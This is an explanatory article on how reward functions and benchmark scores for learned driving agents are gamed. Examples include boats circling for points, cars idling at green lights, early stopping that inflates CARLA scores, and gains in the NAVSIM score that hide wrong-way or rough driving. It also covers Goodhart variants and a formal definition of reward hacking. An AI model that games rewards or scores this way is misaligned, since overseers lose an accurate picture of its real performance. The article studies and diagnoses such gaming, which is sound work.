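# Performance scores for learned agents in safety-critical work: how they are gamed and how experts check them

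## The task, the reward and the score

A learned agent is a computer system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action, using a rule it learned from data or practice rather than one a programmer wrote. Researchers have built such agents to drive cars, direct aircraft and recommend treatment for patients in intensive care. They use numbers to train and judge the agents because good driving and good treatment are hard to measure directly. An agent can raise its number without doing the job better, and sometimes while doing it worse.

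### Agents, policies and returns

An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. For a simulated car, the observation may be a top-down map of the road and nearby traffic, and the action may be a setting of the steering, throttle and brakes. The policy is usually a neural network, and a learning algorithm adjusts it by one of two main methods.

In *imitation learning*, the algorithm trains the agent to copy recorded expert behaviour. A driving agent can be trained this way from recordings of good drivers, without a formula for good driving. The known weakness of this method is that errors compound. A car that drifts slightly off the expert's line meets situations that the recordings do not contain, where it makes more errors. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the agent learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, which is calculated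 by a formula called the *reward function*. The algorithm changes the policy so that the agent collects as much reward as possible.

One attempt at the task, from start to finish, is an *episode*, and the sum of the rewards in an episode is the *return*:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, use a small maze as their example. The agent earns 1 on reaching the goal and 0 at every other step, and a discount shrinks the final reward by one per cent for each step of delay. A run of 15 steps therefore returns about 0.86 and a run of 17 steps about 0.84. Many learning algorithms apply a discount like this even where the task does not call for one. Patterson and colleagues advise researchers to treat such a discount as part of the agent and leave it out when they measure performance. Even in a small maze, then, an algorithm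 can maximise one quantity in training while people judge the result by another.

Reward functions for driving have more parts. In *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), a study of agents driving through simulated towns that were not used in training, people chose the weight of every part. The reward function adds 50 times the progress made along the route at each time step. It subtracts amounts for straying sideways, pointing the wrong way and departing from a set speed. It also subtracts 500 for a collision and adds 200 for reaching the goal, so one collision outweighs two arrivals.

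### One car, measured three ways

People often use "performance" for three different things. The *task* is the job somebody wants done. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the driving task as taking people to their destinations safely, comfortably and efficiently, while following traffic rules and interacting safely with other road users. The *reward function* is the formula used in training. The *score* is the number people use to judge the finished behaviour. The reward may equal the score, approximate it or contain extra terms.

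CARLA, a free driving simulator that many research groups use to compare their agents, shows how the task, the reward and the score can differ. Its main score, the Driving Score, multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor. The factor starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a number below 1: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

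Researchers have trained cars in CARLA with quite different rewards. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) retrained Roach, an earlier RL agent whose reward adds up separate terms for being near a desired speed, position and orientation, which hand-written rules compute at each moment. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car collects the full speed reward until the light changes. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green for a short one, and some of the trained cars sat through the green light and waited for the next red. In many training runs the cars eventually stopped doing this, but the final policies still slowed down on the approach to green lights. The researchers thought this was presumably to catch the red.

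A car that waits at green lights does not get far along its route, so the Driving Score would count against it. But the Driving Score has a fault of its own. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, tested a car trained by imitation on routes averaging 12.4 km, each with around a hundred difficult situations. On such a route every further kilometre adds a fixed amount to route completion, while the infractions along the way keep multiplying the penalty factor down. Write x for the fraction of the route completed, L for its length in kilometres and I for the factor by which a typical kilometre's infractions cut the score. The expected score is then roughly

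100 · x · I^(xL)

which peaks at x = −1/(L ln I). For their car the researchers estimated I at 0.43 and took L as 10.3, which puts the peak at 11.5% of the route, or about 1.2 km. After that point the car loses more by driving on than it gains.

The researchers therefore made the agent stop early by setting its target speed to zero after 1.5 km (the caption of their results table gives 1 km), roughly ten kilometres short of the destination. The average Driving Score rose from 0.96 to 5.10, while route completion fell from 68.5% to 11.5%. The researchers had worked out this trick on paper and added it by hand; the agent did not discover it. They said plainly that it reflected no improvement in driving, and proposed a formula under which stopping early would not raise the score. Version 2.1 of the CARLA leaderboard has since revised the penalty to favour finishing the route, according to *Collision-Aware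 Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026). *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes other gaps in the first version, which did not penalise slow driving and let cars ignore stop signs altogether.

The obvious fix is to make the reward match the score, and Jaeger and colleagues nearly did so. Their replacement reward is based on the share of the route completed at each step. It is reduced for offences such as speeding, and the episode ends at a collision. A car can collect at most 100 percentage points over a route and collects none while waiting. The new agent reached a Driving Score of 64, against 22 for Roach. This closes the gap between reward and score, but the task also includes a comfortable ride. Jaeger and colleagues note that CARLA has no human reference values for comfort, that they set wide limits for it, and that the resulting driving might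 not feel comfortable in a real car.

### Why use a single number

A learning algorithm generally needs a single figure for driving performance because it has to decide whether one version of a policy is better than another. Where two aims conflict, such as arriving sooner and braking more gently, it needs an exchange rate between them. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) formalises this with a performance measure J, which assigns every policy a real number, typically its average return over many episodes, and thereby ranks all policies from worst to best. A different J generally gives a different ranking and a different best policy, so even a perfect optimiser is limited by the choice of J.

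People also need to rank agents. Patterson and colleagues show the learning curve of one agent that gets close to the best possible route through their maze. They remark that it is hard to say whether the agent learned quickly, since there is nothing to compare it with. With a summary number, people can compare agents, settings of the same algorithm, and results from research groups that have never seen each other's cars.

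The reward must also be quick to compute. Jaeger and colleagues trained their CARLA agent on 300 million samples in a week, on one server with eight graphics processors. An instructor who spent one second on each sample would need more than nine years, working nonstop. The reward during training therefore has to be something a computer can calculate with very little computation, which rules out most of what a good instructor would look at.

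Using a single number means someone must decide what goes into it. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. A designer has to measure each of these and weigh it against the rest, and passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians would not all choose the same weights.

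### What safety-critical work adds

Work is safety-critical when a failure can injure or kill people. Competent drivers, controllers and doctors rarely fail in this way, which makes scoring harder. If a policy crashes on one trip in 10,000, about nine in ten tests of 1,000 trips would show no crash. In those tests, the policy's score would look the same as that of a policy that never crashes.

Because bad events are rare, regulators have tried measuring the distance driven per event. California requires companies that test automated cars to report every collision and their miles per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the automation switches off or the safety driver takes over. As Knox and colleagues point out, disengagements often prevent collisions. A company whose safety drivers take over more readily can therefore report fewer miles per disengagement but also fewer collisions,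 without any change in its software.

An agent that learns by trial and error also has to make errors. The agents in CARLA learned to avoid collisions by having them, and nobody could permit an agent to learn that way with patients or airliners. Developers therefore train their agents, and do much of their testing, in simulators or on records of what people did. The resulting score describes the agent's behaviour in the simulator or on those records. Jaeger and colleagues, for instance, leave the transfer of their policy to real cars to future work.

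### The boat race

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for a task that is harder to measure. Every reward and score described so far is a proxy. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or algorithms make it a target. *Gaming*, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, is behaviour that raises the reward or the score without doing the intended task. It need not be intentional. Knox and colleagues find the usual terms unfair to the agent, which has correctly optimised a flawed formula. Theorists later defined formally when a reward can be gamed, but the informal idea came first, and one story did a lot to spread it.

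In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described RL agents trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress. OpenAI assumed that the points would reflect success in the race and included the game in an internal benchmark. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

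The circling was an *emergent behaviour*, meaning that it arose from optimising the reward and nobody had programmed it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) traces it to *reward shaping*, which is rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it can start learning before it first succeeds. The targets were meant to lead the boat round the course, but the boat could hit them without going round it. OpenAI suggested that the agent could learn from human demonstrations, since nearly every human player would try to finish, or that a small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling.

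### Gaming, incompetence and good surprises

In the boat race, anyone can see that the boat is not racing, but in other cases it is often harder to tell what has gone wrong, or whether anything has.

An agent may behave badly simply because it has learned badly. When Jaeger and colleagues trained with Roach's reward but increased the number of samples used for each update from 256 to 1,024, the average Driving Score fell from 34 to 2. On many routes the car did not drive. It collected the rewards for position and orientation and missed most of the reward for speed, and by the end of training it had begun to accelerate but not to steer. To an observer this would look much like the car that waits at green lights, but here the reward function would have given a higher return for proper driving, and the algorithm failed to learn it.

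Knox and colleagues propose a test for loopholes in a reward function. The tester changes a stretch of undesirable behaviour just enough to remove the fault, then computes the return of both versions. If the faulty version has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole, and if it has the lower return, the problem is more likely in the learning. The green-light habit falls somewhere between these two cases. Jaeger and colleagues describe it as both an exploit and a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. In many runs the agent later dropped the habit, which suggests that driving on did bring a higher return in the end.

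The test requires the returns, which published work often omits. Knox and colleagues examined eight papers on RL for driving that used reward shaping, and only three reported the return of the trained policies. The others gave different measures, so readers cannot tell how much of the frequent collisions to attribute to weak learning rather than to a reward that penalized collisions only lightly.

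The opposite mistake is to condemn a good solution because it looks strange. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, surprised experts with a pivotal move against the champion Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37. Krakovna and colleagues compare it with a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. The arm's reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, so the arm flipped the brick over. Both solutions were emergent and scored well. Krakovna and colleagues place them on a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell good solutions like Move 37 from bad ones like the flipped brick. Go is easier to judge because winning is both the task and the score, so a strange move that wins has done what people wanted. A strange manoeuvre by a car or an unusual dose from a treatment policy may score well without doing what people wanted.

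An agent's score can rise while its behaviour gets worse in a way the score doesn't measure. Zhu and colleagues compared several driving agents before and after RL on a benchmark whose score gives no weight to whether the car keeps to the correct direction of travel. One agent, ReCogDrive-2B, raised its score from 0.863 to 0.905, but its compliance with driving direction, measured separately, fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Another, NoRD, improved on both, with its score rising from 0.738 to 0.846 and its compliance from 0.946 to 0.963. The score alone would not have shown this difference, and the researchers could measure it only because they already knew that direction was worth checking. Where nobody can list in advance what is worth checking, someone who knows the work has to watch the agent do it, as experts have done with agents for air traffic control.

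## What a scoring formula leaves out

ReCogDrive-2B, whose score rose while its compliance with driving direction fell, was scored on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recordings of real drives. The agent receives camera images and the car's recent motion from one moment in a recording and submits a plan for the next four seconds. Software then simulates how a car would follow the plan and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS). The other road users repeat what they did in the recording, whatever the simulated car does. Zhu and colleagues examined each stage of this process to find where differences in driving are lost before they can affect the score.

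### From a plan to a number

They write the score as

S = G(h(m(T(u))))

which reads from the inside out. The request, u, is the agent's plan, usually a list of eight positions half a second apart. T is execution: a controller steers a simulated car along the plan as well as it can, and T(u) is the motion that results. The measurements, m, include how far the car gets, how hard it accelerates and whether it stays on the road. The mapping h turns each measurement into a subscore between 0 and 1, often by means of a threshold. Finally, G aggregates the subscores into one number. For PDMS, the aggregation is

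PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it causes one with a static object, and 0 if it causes any other. DAC (drivable-area compliance) falls to 0 if the car leaves the road. Both multiply everything else, so a plan that gets 0 on either scores 0 overall. The terms in the brackets are progress along the route (EP), time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C). TTC checks that the car keeps a margin before a possible crash. A plan that passes every check and has a progress subscore of 0.8 gets (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. If it fails on comfort, it gets 0.75.

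The effect of a small change in behaviour follows from the chain rule. If D is some measured aspect of the driving and c = h(D) is its subscore, then

∂S/∂D = ∂G/∂c × h′(D)

A car can drive differently without changing its total score if the relevant subscore doesn't respond to the behaviour or doesn't affect the total. The score can also stay the same because the controller has removed the difference before measurement begins. Zhu and colleagues tested for all three possibilities.

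### Driving against the traffic

NAVSIM's software computes a subscore for driving direction. The subscore is 1 if the car travels less than two metres in oncoming lanes within any one second, 0.5 if it travels two to six metres, and 0 if it travels farther. PDMS gives this subscore a weight of zero, so changing the subscore does not change PDMS.

To check the consequence, Zhu and colleagues built pairs of trajectories, one along the centre line of the route and the other at the same speed but 1.75 or 3.5 metres to one side. They kept a pair only if both passed the gates, had identical subscores for time to collision and comfort, and differed by less than 0.1 metres in progress. They also checked lane directions against the map, since the recordings come from Singapore, where traffic keeps left, as well as from the United States. This left 42 pairs in 37 scenes. On average the shifted trajectories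 travelled 8.80 metres against the direction of the lane, but the mean difference in PDMS was 0.000019.

They then recalculated the score for the same pairs with direction included. If direction had a weight of 2, the same as comfort, the wrong-way trajectories would have lost 0.157. They would have lost 0.278 with a weight of 5, and 0.797 with direction as a third gate.

Because the formula gives direction compliance zero weight, the result of the pair test follows almost directly from it. We can't tell from the formula whether agents trained on the score will drift into the wrong lane. Zhu and colleagues compared agents trained by imitation with the same agents after RL. ReCogDrive-2B gained 0.042 in PDMS but lost 0.013 in direction compliance, and ReCogDrive-8B gained 0.035 and lost 0.006. DiffusionDrive gained 0.029 and lost 0.013 between its first version, trained by imitation, and its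 second, trained with RL. These losses are small, and the zero weight explains only why they did not lower the score. Something else in the training may have caused them.

More direct evidence comes from TOAD, a method that leaves the trained network unchanged and searches for better plans while the car drives. It generates variations on a plan, predicts the PDMS of each and searches further around the best ones. After one round of search, the candidates with the highest predicted score had gained 0.008 in actual PDMS, but their average direction compliance had fallen from 0.94 to 0.91. TOAD normally adds penalties for discomfort and for straying from the original plans. With these penalties, the selected plans had higher direction compliance after ten rounds (0.931, against 0.906 without them). In a second release, whose search objective includes direction, compliance rose slightly during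 the search. But the two releases also differ in their networks and their other weights, so it is unclear how much of the rise is due to the direction term.

### Limits that nearly every plan passes

Comfort has a weight in PDMS, but it rarely changes the score. The comfort subscore is 1 if six quantities stay within fixed limits throughout the four seconds, and 0 otherwise. The six include acceleration, the rate of turning and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. In 291,504 evaluations, Zhu and colleagues found 410 failures, or 0.14%. The check on sideways acceleration cannot fail, because the simulated car's motion model always gives a value of zero. They also found that in a set of difficult scenes, even the quantity nearest to its limit reached only about a third of it on average, both for the two versions of DiffusionDrive and for the recorded human drivers.

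Inside the limits, h′(D) is zero, so a gentle plan and a rough one get the same subscore. This matters when an agent uses the score to choose between plans. The second version of DiffusionDrive produces 800 candidates for each scene. In 274 of the 450 difficult scenes, several candidates tied for the highest PDMS, and the average tie involved about 147 of them. The tied plans ranged from steady to weaving. Their heading jitter, which adds up the variation in successive changes of direction, was between 0.43 and 7.29 radians.

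An agent's ride can also get rougher as training raises its score. Plan-R1 is an agent for nuPlan, an older benchmark that lets the agent replan as it drives and has its own pass-or-fail comfort term. RL raised Plan-R1's score from 0.855 to 0.889 in traffic replayed from a recording. The average peak in forward-and-backward jerk also rose, from 0.765 to 0.901 m/s³, but the comfort term did not clearly change. A passenger might not notice the difference, since NAVSIM's limit for the same quantity is 4.13 m/s³, several times higher than either figure. The plans themselves also became less jittery after RL.

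The obvious fix is a comfort subscore that falls gradually as the ride gets rougher. Zhu and colleagues tried three such formulas on the plans of the two DiffusionDrive versions. The second version kept between 65% and 98% of its lead over the first, so the coarse comfort test explains at most part of that lead. But a gradual subscore still measures the motion of the simulated car, which can differ considerably from the plan.

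### What the controller smooths out

A linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard type of controller, makes the simulated car follow its plan. The controller balances deviation from the path against the effort of steering and accelerating, and it smooths out abrupt changes in the plan. After RL, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

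Zhu and colleagues also edited plans to see whether the score would change. Averaging each position in DiffusionDrive's plans with its neighbours removed 70 to 74% of the heading jitter and changed the mean PDMS by less than 0.01. Qwen-Drive's plans vary more in speed than in direction, so the researchers smoothed the speed and kept the path unchanged. The largest planned rate of speed change fell from 2.46 to 1.31 m/s², and the score changed by 0.0002. In one scene they chose as an illustration, a visibly weaving plan from DiffusionDrive scored 0.979, while the human driver's actual path scored 0.878.

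One can defend scoring the car's motion rather than its plan, because passengers feel only the motion, and a controller that turns a rough plan into a smooth ride is doing its job. Zhu and colleagues accept this, but the defence assumes that the car on the road will have the same controller as the car in the benchmark.

### When execution changes

To find out what happens without that controller, they switched to WorldEngine, a simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves. The agent replans every half second, eight times in four seconds. In one condition, the LQR controller drove the car. In the other, called playback, the simulator placed the car exactly at its planned positions. Both conditions used the same scenes, scoring, random seeds and recorded movements of other traffic, and each agent's first plan was identical in both. The 288 scenes came from a set of hard cases in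 which another planner had failed.

The table shows the change in PDMS from the imitation-trained version to the RL version, except for TOAD, where it shows the change from driving without search to driving with search.

| Agent | With the LQR controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
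| TOAD | +0.073 | +0.093 |

For three of the five agents, RL produced a clear gain with the controller but a clear loss with playback. With the controller, Qwen-Drive left the road in 66 scenes before RL and 27 after it. With playback, the number rose from 26 to 111. The imitation-trained version had scored higher with playback than with the controller (0.787 against 0.697), so playback was not simply a harder test.

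Qwen-Drive's speeds suggest that its RL version sped up because the car kept driving the fast opening of each plan and never reached the slower part. In an earlier set of playback runs, 82.6% of that version's plans had the car slowing down between 0.5 and 1 second into the plan. The simulator carries out only the first half second of a plan before the agent makes a new one. The new plan usually set a higher speed for the same moment than the old one had, by about 2.2 m/s on average. In one scene the car went from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road. The imitation-trained version stopped first, then went on towards the same junction and stayed on the road. With the LQR controller the upward revisions were much smaller, about 0.6 m/s.

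Most of the failures seem to come from replanning. When Zhu and colleagues kept Qwen-Drive's first plan fixed and replaced the controller with playback, the RL version's score changed by only 0.005. They make no causal claim, because they have not isolated which part of the requested motion the controller would need to filter out to prevent the failures.

No real car follows its plan exactly, so the reversal does not mean that RL made these agents worse drivers. The gain depended on both the agent and the controller, so a manufacturer that fits a different controller cannot count on keeping it. The experiment does not show whether this holds over longer drives or in traffic that reacts to the car.

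### NoRD

NoRD improved on most of the measures that got worse for other agents. RL raised its PDMS by 0.108, the largest gain among the agents Zhu and colleagues compared, and its direction compliance and lane keeping also improved. Its plans became steadier, with heading jitter falling from 0.99 to 0.78 radians, and it improved under both kinds of execution. The distance between its planned and executed paths did not clearly change.

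There are two plausible reasons. NoRD picks its plans from a fixed set of trajectories derived from human driving, which limits how strange its plans can be. It also started with a low score. Even after RL it scored 0.846, below the 0.863 that ReCogDrive-2B scored before RL, and an agent that makes many obvious errors can raise its score by correcting them. Zhu and colleagues mention both possibilities and say that testing the effect of the fixed set would require comparing agents that differ only in whether they use it.

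A subscore can also rise for reasons its name doesn't suggest. NoRD's progress subscore rose by 0.091, mainly because more of its plans passed both gates. PDMS sets progress to zero for any plan that fails a gate. The share of plans that passed both rose from 81.7% to 92.3%, while average progress among the passing plans barely changed, from 0.846 to 0.847. The plans became slightly slower and shorter. NoRD had learned to stay on the road and avoid collisions more often, which is arguably a better result than the faster driving that the subscore's name suggests.

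### What the revised score repaired

The second version of NAVSIM introduced an Extended PDM Score (EPDMS). Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, who found that NAVSIM and a CARLA benchmark rank eight agents similarly but not identically, give its formula, which written out is

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

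Driving-direction compliance (DDC) and traffic-light compliance (TLC) are now gates. Lane keeping (LK) fails if the car stays more than half a metre from the centre line for two seconds outside intersections. History comfort (HC) applies the old comfort test to the recorded past and the simulated future together. Extended comfort (EC) fails if the motions resulting from two consecutive plans differ too much at the same moments. The formula also waives the penalty for breaking a rule if the human driver broke it in the same scene.

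EPDMS adds a check on driving direction, so a car that travels far enough in an oncoming lane now scores zero, except at intersections, which the check leaves out. When Zhu and colleagues applied EPDMS to the plans they already had, ReCogDrive-2B's gain from RL shrank from 0.042 to 0.019, and DiffusionDrive's from 0.029 to 0.003, too little to distinguish from no gain. ReCogDrive-2B still scored higher after RL, even though its lane-keeping subscore had dropped from 0.860 to 0.802. Even with more terms in the sum, gains on some can still outweigh a loss on another, so the total doesn't reveal the loss.

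EPDMS does little about the thresholds. Among DiffusionDrive's 800 candidates per scene, two or more tied for the highest score in 269 scenes, compared with 274 under PDMS. EPDMS also keeps the controller, so the comfort terms still measure the car's motion after the controller has smoothed it.

Extended comfort revealed inconsistent motion between consecutive plans that PDMS had missed. In the official test for the new version, agents make new plans for 450 recorded scenes and for 5,462 synthetic ones that start the car in a different state. In the recorded scenes, the extended-comfort subscore fell after RL from 0.764 to 0.329 for ReCogDrive-2B and from 0.813 to 0.342 for Qwen-Drive, which means their motion was inconsistent much more often. Over the whole test, the two ReCogDrive agents and Qwen-Drive had no clear gain or loss from RL, while NoRD gained 0.079. The new formula may not fully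 explain these results, because the test uses computer-rendered images even for the recorded scenes, and the agents' earlier advantage was measured on real ones. These agents were also not trained on EPDMS, so their results do not show what would happen to it as a training target.

### Slow driving on the first CARLA leaderboard

CARLA's Driving Score, which multiplies route completion by a factor for each infraction, combines its parts more simply than PDMS does. On the first CARLA leaderboard, each collision reduced a car's score by 35 to 50%, depending on what it hit, while slow driving was not penalized, so it made sense to drive slowly. According to *PlanT 2.0*, cars drove so slowly there that pedestrians became irrelevant. The original PlanT, an agent that learned by imitation, matched its expert on this leaderboard even though it ignored pedestrians, failed to respect stop signs and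 drove unnaturally slowly. The experts that supplied the training data also drove slowly. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe one rule-based expert with four target speeds, the highest of which was 8 m/s, or about 29 km/h.

The leaderboard's other figures were little help in finding out how a car had driven. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) notes that researchers usually did not report them because they knew the leaderboard computed them incorrectly. If an agent's software crashed, the leaderboard gave the route a Driving Score of 0 without a warning, so a very low score could result from either bad driving or a software failure.

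The second leaderboard added harder situations and a penalty factor of 0.70 for driving too slowly. PDM-Lite, the rule-based expert that Zimmerlin and colleagues used to train their car, plans speeds of up to 72 km/h.

### Why stopping halfway can beat finishing

Zimmerlin and colleagues raised their car's score on the second leaderboard's long routes by stopping it early. Stopping early can raise the score even when there are only a few collisions, for example if the car hits one vehicle in every quarter of its route and each collision multiplies the score by 0.60.

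| Share of route completed | Penalty factor | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 0.216 | 0.162 |
| 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The third quarter of the route adds 0.25 to the completed share, but the third collision cuts the total score by 40%, so the car ends up with a lower score than it had at the halfway point. It would score highest by stopping there.

In the formula that Zimmerlin and colleagues derived for the expected score, I^L is the penalty factor for the entire route, written here as P. The best place to stop is x = −1/ln P, which in this example is 49% of the way along. Finishing is the best choice only if P is at least 1/e, or about 0.37, which corresponds to a limit of just under two vehicle collisions in total, however long the route.

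Few agents could meet that standard on twelve-kilometre routes. Zimmerlin and colleagues report that even PDM-Lite, which reads the positions of other road users directly from the simulator, averaged a penalty factor of 0.44. Their own trained car, with its early stop switched off, averaged 0.04. Closely related versions scored between 82 and 87 on 400 short routes with one difficult situation each, but the car scored 1.08 on the long routes, with the test town kept out of its training data. A car that hits another vehicle in one situation out of five will have about twenty such collisions on a route with a hundred situations, which reduces a score of 100 to 0.004 (100 × 0.6²⁰).

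Zimmerlin and colleagues used the early stop in their entry to the 2024 CARLA challenge, which came second in the track for cars that rely on their own sensors. They claim that every good submission to the leaderboard used some form of early termination, "either explicitly or implicitly". Their evidence is that no entry in their comparison completed more than 18.1% of its routes. This doesn't show that other teams stopped early on purpose, since a car that gets stuck behind an obstacle also completes little of its route.

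The ranking was still uncertain. *CarLLaVA* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the winning entry, which completed 18.1% of its routes and scored 6.9, against 5.2 for the runner-up. Renz and colleagues put the lead at 32.6%. On the validation routes, stopping early had multiplied the runner-up's score by about five, so a lead of that size could come from where the two cars stopped as easily as from how they drove. Zimmerlin and colleagues add that identical agents' scores sometimes differed by more than one point between submissions.

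### Counting infractions by the kilometre

As a replacement, Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a normalised driving score. It multiplies route completion by I, the penalty for a typical kilometre's infractions, instead of by the penalty for every infraction so far:

normalised score = 100 · x · I

If a car commits infractions at a steady rate, the infraction factor I stays constant and the score rises in a straight line until the end of the route. If the unit of distance is a quarter of the route, the four scores in the example with one collision per quarter become 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60.

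The new formula gives higher scores than the old one for the same driving. To bring scores back into the usual range, Zimmerlin and colleagues cut every penalty factor to a fifth in their tests, so the factor for hitting a vehicle became 0.12. With these factors, the car that kept going scored 4.94 on the validation routes. Multiplying the averages they report for the car that stopped early gives a score of about 2. Under the official score, the car that stopped early had scored higher.

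The normalised score penalises the frequency of infractions rather than their number. A car that hits one vehicle per kilometre gets the same penalty factor on a twelve-kilometre route as on a two-kilometre one, even though it causes six times as many collisions there. Some people will find that too lenient. *PlanT 2.0* uses the normalised score for the long validation routes and keeps the official score for shorter ones. On the long routes, its agent scored 28.6 and PDM-Lite scored 61.55.

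Other researchers shortened the routes. According to *ETA* (2025), scores on the second leaderboard were so low that methods were hard to tell apart, and the leaderboard's test server was temporarily closed to new submissions as of December 2024. Bench2Drive, a widely used alternative, has 220 routes of about 150 metres with one difficult situation each. A car that hits a single vehicle on these routes still does better by finishing, since 0.60 is above the threshold of 0.37. But Wang and colleagues describe how Bench2Drive also moved the penalty for slow driving from the main score to a separate efficiency figure, with a more generous time limit. The agent Hydra-NeXt scored 65.89 under the stricter CARLA rules and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's.

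## Why training widens the gap between score and task

A score that omits part of the task can still rank ordinary drivers correctly. Few people drive in the oncoming lane, so a score that omits direction of travel seldom ranks them wrongly. Training favours the policies with the highest scores, and some of those policies score highly because of what the score omits.

Suppose the proxy for good driving is progress, while the true value is progress minus 20 times the risk of a crash. Three policies are available:

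| Policy | Progress (proxy) | Risk | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.05 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 0.10 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 0.40 | 1 |

Someone who had seen only A and B would find progress a good measure, since B makes more progress and is also the better policy. An algorithm choosing by progress would pick B from those two, but if it could also find C, it would pick C, the worst of the three. Longer training, larger networks and finer control over the car can all widen the range of policies an algorithm can find, even though the proxy stays the same.

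No formula gives the true value of real driving, so researchers studying the gap between score and task write two formulas, treat one as the true reward and train agents on the other. Their experiments show what happens when the two formulas disagree, but readers can still dispute which one better describes the task.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise.

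*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because the proxy matches the goal imperfectly. Suppose a company tests 100 driving policies on 20 trips each and keeps the one with the highest score. The winner is probably good, but it probably also met easy traffic, so it will tend to score lower on its next 20 trips. If luck and quality vary equally from policy to policy, and both follow bell curves, on average half of the winner's lead over the average policy is luck. According to *Embedded Agency*, this seems the easiest variant to deal with because a statistician can correct for it.

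In *extremal* Goodhart, the relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme values. In town traffic, drivers who cover more distance in a minute may well be those who read the traffic best. But a driver who takes bends too fast in order to cover more distance will leave the road. Data from ordinary drivers contain little evidence of this change because they rarely go that fast.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. In air traffic control, few instructions go with few conflicts between aircraft because quiet sectors have few of both. An agent rewarded for giving few instructions does not make the traffic lighter, and it leaves more conflicts unresolved.

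*Adversarial* Goodhart requires someone to manipulate the measure. For example, a company can raise its miles per disengagement by testing on empty roads. A sufficiently capable agent could also manipulate its own measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied language models trained against learned judges. It says these models were not expected to be powerful enough to do this, and warns that its results might not hold for models that are.

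Over-optimising a proxy can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between the measure and the goal. Harm is more likely when the tail is long, meaning that very large discrepancies are not especially rare. Intuitively, the top-ranked policies are then likely to be the ones with the most inaccurate scores, like policy C.

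### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition of the problem. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under the proxy and J₂ its expected return under the true reward. The two reward functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

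A proxy is hackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy to another in the set can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. Progress is hackable on the set {A, B, C} because switching from B to C raises the proxy from 7 to 9 and lowers the true value from 5 to 1. It is unhackable on the set {A, B}. Ties do not count as hacking, so an unhackable proxy may give the same return to two policies that differ in true value.

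Their main theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, in which every state is reachable, and to rewards that depend on the current step rather than the whole history. A policy may choose its actions at random, but it must use the same probabilities whenever it is in the same state. Suppose a set of such policies contains an open set, meaning roughly that it contains some policy and every policy with close enough action probabilities. If two reward functions are unhackable on this set, and neither gives every policy the same return, they rank all the policies in the set identically. The set of all such policies meets this condition, so an informative proxy is unhackable on it only if it ranks all the policies as the true reward does.

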